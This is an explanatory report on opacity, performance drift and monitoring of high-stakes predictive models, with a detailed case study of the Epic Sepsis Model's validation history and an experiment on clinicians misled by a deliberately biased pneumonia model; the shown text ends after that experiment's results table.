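# Assurance of high-stakes AI decisions through explanation and performance monitoring

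## Opacity, drift and assurance explained

Hospitals, police forces, probation services and banks use software to help them decide whom to treat, search, detain or lend to. Most of these systems are built around a predictive model, a rule that a computer has usually derived from records of past cases. The model takes facts about a person or a scene (its inputs, or features) and returns a score, for instance a 30% chance that a patient has a dangerous infection. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alert or reports a match.

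Such systems have two recurring problems. Opacity means that the people who use, check or are subject to a system cannot tell why it gave an output. Performance drift is a change, usually a fall, in a deployed system's accuracy over time. Assurance is the work of showing that a system is acceptable for its use, and it has to address both problems.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes between the two. Its main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, yet its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. Disclosure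 does not help when a model is too complicated. An expert may be able to inspect every one of the millions of numbers in a deep neural network and still have no idea why it labelled a scan as cancer.

Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether an error changed the score.

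### Interpretable models and explanations made afterwards

One answer to complexity is to avoid it by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Rudin gives an example that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

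A simple type of model is not always easy to understand, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that a long enough list of rules is as impossible for a reader to follow as a neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity.

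The other answer is to keep the complicated model and explain its outputs afterwards. An explanation method identifies what in the input or the model led to an output. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. For images, a saliency map highlights the regions that most affected the result, but it can convey little. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight much the same parts of one photograph of a dog.

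Researchers disagree about how much accuracy interpretable models lose. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for tabular data with meaningful features, and reports that competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. Lipton is warier of giving up predictive power to meet demands for transparency. They disagree less than it seems, because Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data. For photographs, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability.

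### Shapley values, worked through

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let F be the set of all features and f(S) the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

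where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that learning i makes. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average difference a feature makes, over every order in which one could learn the features.

Take a model with two features, A and B. Its output is 0.10 with neither known, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.50 with both. There are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half:

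A: ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.25

B: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.15

The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.10 and 0.50. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that split an output into a sum of feature shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

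The calculation depends on choices that don't appear in the final numbers. To treat a feature as unknown, the software averages over a reference population, and a different population gives different shares. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at twenty features, so the software samples them. It also often treats the features as independent when they are not.

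A deeper limit is that Shapley values can be correct for one patient without distinguishing between models that treat other patients differently. In the same example, a second model could start at 0.10, add 0.25 for A and add 0.15 for B, with no interaction between them. It would give this patient the same output and Shapley values as the first model, but for a patient with A alone it would return 0.35, where the first returns 0.30.

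Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, rather than how plausible it sounds. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests. Criminal history and age correlate with race, so an explanation that defendants score high because they are black could reproduce the model's outputs quite well even though the model never used race. She concludes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. This is stronger than her argument needs, since a summary can leave things out without misstating them. But a user who sees only the summary cannot tell an omission from an error. Later work has not solved the problem. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds that the faithfulness of importance measures varies with the task and the model, and cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful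 measures may be impossible.

### Three ways the world can change

X stands for the inputs and Y for the true outcome. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how common the outcome is (its prevalence), and P(Y|X) how likely the outcome is for a given input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies the changes that harm medical models by whether P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X) shifts.

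In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital might use a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones, in whom the same signs indicate the same disease. The model can still perform worse, because its training data included few such patients and it may have learned the relation between signs and disease poorly for that age group.

Prevalence shift, often called label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Sick people look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them, so the correct risk score for a given set of signs changes. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and one patient's signs put the risk at 50%. By Bayes' rule, those signs multiply the odds by 19, from 5:95 to 1:1. If prevalence falls to 2%, the same signs multiply odds of 2:98 by 19, and the patient's risk is 28%, but an unadjusted model still returns 50%.

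Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now implies a different probability of an outcome. The textbook definition holds P(X) fixed, though in practice both often change together. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. When laboratories adopted more sensitive tests, a detectable level of troponin no longer meant the same thing.

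### Measures of accuracy

The most widely quoted measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, doctors would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery, yet the AUROC would not change.

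Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to have the condition. Calibration can fail while AUROC holds steady, as it did in a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury that Guan and colleagues describe. When the probabilities are off, a decision threshold no longer reflects the judgement behind it. For example, the usual 10% threshold for the ovarian model expresses a judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each necessary one.

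Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity (the share of true cases that trigger an alert), specificity (the share of non-cases that do not) and prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [ sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ]

Consider 10,000 patients and an alarm with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90.

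| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 300 | 120 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | about 11% |

The model, its sensitivity and its specificity are unchanged, but nurses who used to answer about three false alerts for every real one now answer about eight. The total number of alerts has fallen by 12%, which anyone tracking only that total might mistake for an improvement.

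The effect is severe where disease is rare. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, and doctors regularly check patients with the condition for early growths. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which eleven teams submitted models to find such growths in images. The organisers resampled their test images so that normal ones outnumbered growths 100 to 1, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. Several models discriminated well overall, but for most the positive predictive value stayed low because growths were so rare. At that ratio, a detector with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90 would be right in about 8% of its alerts, compared with 56% on the original images, which had about seven normal ones for each growth.

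Some researchers conclude that AUROC misleads when cases are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and that the mistake is to treat it as a measure of usefulness. On either view, a buyer needs to know the positive predictive value at the prevalence where the system will run.

### Monitoring and its blind spots

Performance monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system's inputs, outputs and errors against limits set in advance. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring with two statistical tests. The first checks whether the data have changed since release. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ (M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁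 is current performance).

The second test needs labels, the true outcomes to compare with predictions, and these often arrive late or never. Guan and colleagues describe substitutes that compare recent inputs or recent scores with an older sample. These checks are quick and easy to run, but they cannot detect pure concept drift. Such drift by definition leaves P(X) unchanged, so a fixed model produces the same spread of scores as before, however wrong they have become. The checks can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the data.

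Averages can also hide a decline in one group. If sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.20 for a group that accounts for 5% of true cases, the overall figure falls only to 0.58. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

### What assurance means

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as "the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system", which for AI is its trustworthiness. It adds that no single technique is enough. Assurance can take the written form of an assurance case. *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes this as "a set of structured claims, arguments, and evidence which gives confidence"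 that a system will have the qualities in question. The document is under review after a change in the law. A hospital might claim that at least one alert in five is correct, offer test results as evidence, and argue that the test patients resemble its own. The ICO also expects the argument to show how monitoring and re-assessment will keep the controls effective. A sound case also states the conditions under which it fails, such as a fall in prevalence to 2% for the alarm in the table above.

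### Why the two problems compound

An explanation describes how the model produced a score, not whether the score is still correct. If the score of 0.50 for the patient with features A and B was right when prevalence was 5%, the patient's true risk is 28% once prevalence drops to 2%. The Shapley values remain 0.25 and 0.15 as long as the software keeps its original reference population. They still add up, and a doctor will still find them sensible because A and B do point to the disease. Nothing on the screen shows the error, and the reasons may even make the doctor more confident in the score.

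Explanation can help before the change happens. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk can object at once. Rudin mentions an X-ray model that relied on the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A hospital that knows about such a dependence knows what to monitor.

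Monitoring can show that errors have risen without showing why. If positive predictive value falls by half, the cause may be lower prevalence, a new laboratory test or a software update that corrupted one input, and each needs a different repair. For prevalence shift, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) sets out a way to adjust a classifier using an estimate of the new prevalence, with no newly labelled images. That adjustment would not fix concept drift, because it would leave the outdated relation between inputs and outcomes in place. Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis. Attributions can help to find the cause, and some researchers track them over time to detect drift, though this reveals only some kinds.

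Secrecy makes the search even harder. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to check how each of a model's variables maps onto their records whenever they change their records software. A hospital cannot do this if it does not know which variables the model uses.

Good monitoring would make explanation unnecessary if labels came promptly, covered every group and settled every individual case, but they seldom do. Lipton notes that if trust means only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy. But a model's average performance is of little help to a person who wants to contest a detention. Explanation is not enough on its own either, because even a perfectly faithful account of a model does not measure its errors. A decision system may have explanation, monitoring, both or neither.

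| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | Staff learn that errors have risen and have somewhere to look for the cause | Reasons stay plausible while accuracy falls unseen |
| **Not explained** | Staff learn that errors have risen and must guess at the repair | The fault surfaces only through the harm it does |

A system may not belong in the cell of this table to which it is officially assigned. A system with an unfaithful explanation belongs in the bottom row, whatever the vendor calls it, and one whose monitoring depends on labels that take a year to arrive stays in the right-hand column for that year. For a sepsis alarm, a police camera or a reoffending score, the questions are which of the four cells the system actually occupied and what the missing check would have caught.

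## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat them early. The first signs are vague, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the medical record. The most widely used program comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

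### A simple formula under commercial secrecy

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised regression with static coefficients. Such a model multiplies each fact in the record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps a weight small during training unless the data clearly support a larger one. Epic fitted the weights on about 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations. The software scored every inpatient between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

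This is one of the simplest types of model, so its opacity came from ownership rather than complexity, as with COMPAS. Outside researchers complained that the model was proprietary, while Epic maintained that its customers had "complete transparency", as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Both claims can be true, because a hospital with a licence could look up how the model worked, but a patient or an independent researcher could not.

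### The surge of alerts in 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether other hospitals had the same problem. They counted at most one alert per patient per day in four health systems and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first covid case. From three weeks before that date to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

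Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both published explanations. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the Michigan alerts, which it calls spurious, to drift. It argues that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They write that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts, and they note that they did not measure the model's accuracy.

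The counts allow a rough check. If hospitals had only sent home people who never set off the alarm, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to about 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients with higher scores than before. Some of those patients may have been at real risk of sepsis and others may have had covid symptoms that resembled it, but nobody can tell them apart without labels. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model discriminated about equally well among patients with and without covid, which is evidence against a collapse in accuracy but does not rule out miscalibration.

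Michigan did not need to settle the question before acting, because accurate alerts can also overwhelm nurses, and the hospital's procedures for responding to an alert were designed for bacterial infections. But the first warning came from complaints on the wards, and counting alerts could not show whether the model had ever been accurate.

### The first large outside validation

The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

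Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients whom the model caught, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 6,971 patients with alerts to find those 183, or 38 for each one.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals carry out before using the model. It said that their threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. The choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor results. The researchers' threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold would also not affect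 the AUROC of 0.63, which measures performance across all thresholds.

The two sides also measured sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset differently. That fits a later study, cited by Dutta and colleagues, in which the model reached 0.83 when researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

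Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 from 11 sites and obtained an AUROC of 0.65, with individual results ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of cases, had the two lowest figures, and the hospital where it was rarest, at 4%, had one among the highest. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The average of 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at any particular hospital. The three studies are also not fully independent, because two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods.

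The same review found that Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care, scored 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80.

### Scores from before treatment began

An alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors have recognised the problem. Most validations check whether the score rose before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the septic hospitalisations that Kamran and colleagues examined, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) before that point.

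The researchers took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 and scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

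The performance in the last row is no better than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, so an alert at that stage, with a positive predictive value of 5%, gave a doctor no information about the patient's risk. The 0.87 in the first row was measured on the same model but includes scores from after the diagnosis, so a hospital that saw only that figure would have thought the alarm was excellent.

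Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors' decisions, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographic details and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Limited early data could therefore account for more than half of the drop, and reliance on doctors' decisions probably accounts for much of the rest. The simple model could also hardly predict sepsis before doctors suspected it, which suggests that the task itself is difficult.

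Evidence on whether patients benefited is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Epic answered the Michigan study by pointing to research at other organisations. One of these, the Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth, ran a randomised comparison in its emergency department. Patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. The alerts also went to pharmacists, so some of the benefit may have come from faster teamwork rather than earlier recognition of sepsis. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A third reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after its alert went live, but it compared two periods and relied on billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues consider it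 prone to bias.

### What a look inside could have shown

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00. At 10:15 the software reads the order and the score crosses the threshold. At 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria. The usual validation would count this as a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. At Michigan, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before patients met the criteria, as in this example.

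In a model this simple, an explanation would have exposed the dependence. A logistic regression adds up its terms on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the software treats the features as independent, the Shapley value of feature i on that scale is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the patient's value and x̄ᵢ the average in the reference population. Suppose that the weight for an antibiotic order is 1.2 and that 20% of reference patients have one. Before the order, the feature's share is 1.2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.24. Afterwards it is 1.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.96. The patient's estimated odds of sepsis have more than tripled, although nothing about the patient's body has changed.

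A hospital pharmacist who saw antibiotics listed among the top reasons for an alert could have asked who had ordered them and when. Even a plain list of the model's variables could have prompted the question. A busy doctor at the bedside might not have asked it.

The explanation could not have shown how much harm the model's dependence on antibiotic orders did. An antibiotic order is a good sign of infection, so giving it a large weight can be reasonable, but it is an error when the alarm is meant to warn the doctor who placed the order. Removing the variable might not have solved the problem, because other entries in the record may also have reflected the doctors' suspicion. Kamran and colleagues suggested antibiotic use only as a likely cause, and the AUROC was lower before the first diagnostic test order (0.49) than before the first treatment order (0.55). Only a test with the right time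 cut-off could establish that the warnings came too late.

Epic's customers could therefore have had an explanation, but few hospitals had measured the model's accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. Most users of version 1 were probably in the right-hand column of the four-cell table, where nobody monitors accuracy. Patients were in the bottom row because they had no access to the formula.

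### Version 2 and the case for local validation

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can also tune the model on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, trained its copy on about 250,000 patient encounters.

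Wong, Currey and colleagues tested tuned copies of the alarm on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. They set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases so that they could compare the sites.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
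| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. This time the vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

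The differences between the columns are the best argument for local validation, because a buyer could not have worked out any of them from Epic's figures. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, which has to lower the threshold to 14. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

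The sensitivity of 60% also overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

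Version 2 is harder to interpret than version 1, and its list of inputs does not show whether Epic has fixed the old fault. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 2 addresses earlier methodological concerns, but Dutta and colleagues list the medicines a patient has received among its inputs without specifying which ones. The best evidence is therefore the test that used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. With that restriction, AUROC at the four sites fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

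Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy at Mass General Brigham did not fall significantly before treatment. Their figures support this for blood cultures and antibiotics, but for scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the main definition of sepsis. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the cut-off may have changed which patients they were comparing. Even 0.75 is far better than the 0.47 of version 1.

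False alarms remain a burden. Staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would occur within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual scoring method overstates how well such alarms perform. It gives each patient a single score, normally the highest before sepsis or discharge. Patients without sepsis have less time to set off a false alarm because they go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours in this study, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

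These researchers studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston with an untuned copy of version 2. Its AUROC was 0.86 when scored per patient. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. They also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. With muting, an early false alert could suppress a later correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, though they accept that it cannot make alerts more accurate. At their sites, the AUROC for individual predictions was much higher, between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours. Tuning may explain part of the gap, and the method of averaging may explain more of it, so the 0.62 should not be treated as typical of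 version 2.

Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. Epic told researchers that 125 organisations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2 in May 2025. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1. This weakens Epic's response to the meta-analysis. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes a spokesperson who said that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models, that the current model can be adapted to each site, and that Epic already advises customers to validate locally. These points are compatible with the evidence, but they do not help patients in hospitals that still use version 1.

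### Three definitions of sepsis

No laboratory test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers infer it from the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, which the software identifies from cultures and antibiotics. Epic trains version 2 on this definition. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, is based on signs of inflammation and organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, which public-health officials use to track sepsis, requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

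| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. The model's scores for the same patients look best under SEP-1 by one measure and under Sepsis-3 by the other. A contractual guarantee of an AUROC of 0.90 therefore means little unless the contract also specifies the definition of sepsis. If a hospital changed its definition during monitoring, its recorded AUROC could fall from 0.94 to 0.85 even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

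The study also tracked accuracy week by week and found no drift. This is mildly reassuring, but the study ran only from mid-March to the end of August 2024, so it missed most of the winter respiratory infection season.

### Alerts that change their own labels

Once doctors respond to an alarm, the records no longer show what would have happened without it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that effective treatment of high-risk patients prevents some of the predicted events. The model was fitted to patients whose doctors were not acting on its scores, so its predictions may stop being accurate when doctors use them to prevent those events.

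The alarm from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. If nobody acts on its alerts, 500 patients develop sepsis, and the alarm flags 300 of them along with 950 others. But if early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 300, the 150 patients it helped are recorded as false alarms.

A second effect works in the opposite direction, because an alert can lead the records to show sepsis where there was none. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt them to do both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause. The last column of the table assumes 150 such patients among those with alerts.

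| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents 150 cases | Treatment prevents 150 cases and alerts add 150 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 500 | 350 | 500 |
| Recorded cases with an alert | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 24% | 12% | 24% |

In the middle column, an alarm that prevented sepsis in 150 people appears to have lost half of its precision. A monitoring team that relied on these figures might switch it off. In the last column, every figure is back to normal, although half of the apparent successes are wrong diagnoses.

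Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced their labels and inflated the model's accuracy. They offer two reassurances. The first is that sepsis was as common after version 2 arrived as before, but the last column shows that this would also happen if the two effects cancelled out. The second, which is stronger, is that all four sites had used version 1's alerts for some time, and only the source of the alerts changed. But doctors saw only version 2's alerts during the study, while version 1 ran in the background, so any extra diagnoses the alerts prompted would have favoured version 2 in the comparison.

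Silent trials avoid this problem because nobody sees the scores. Mass General Brigham and Tufts ran version 2 silently and obtained per-patient AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86, respectively, under Sepsis-3. Both values are within the range at the four live sites, which suggests that the distortion at those sites was not large.

Retraining the model on a hospital's own records can make the problem worse. In data like those in the middle column, 150 patients with alarming signs are recorded as having stayed free of sepsis. A model retrained on such data will give those signs less weight and raise fewer alerts for the patients whom treatment had been saving. The pneumonia model rated asthma as protective for the same reason.

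A silent trial gives a hospital clean labels before release, but monitoring has to continue after doctors start acting on the alerts. The hospital can withhold alerts from a random group of patients and compare outcomes, as MetroHealth did. This comparison measures whether the alarm helps, which matters more than its AUROC, but withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once staff believe they save lives. Another option is to predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this approach and notes that data from randomised trials suit it best. Ordinary records are suitable only if researchers adjust for why doctors treated some patients and not others. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for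 patient care and could not turn them off.

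## Doctors given explanations of a faulty model

Much of the hope for explanation is that people will read a model's reasons, notice when they are odd and discard the output. For example, a pharmacist who sees antibiotics among the reasons for a sepsis alert might realise that the alert has come too late. People who follow wrong advice instead are over-relying on the model. Researchers can take a model they know is faulty, give it to doctors with and without an explanation, and measure which of the two happens.

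### A model that read age as pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published such an experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for an online survey. Participants saw cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

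One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. A random half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map, a coloured heat map laid over each X-ray. In the university's examples, the standard model's map highlighted the lung, while the age model's map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Jabbour told the trade publication The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

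Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

| Predictions shown | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

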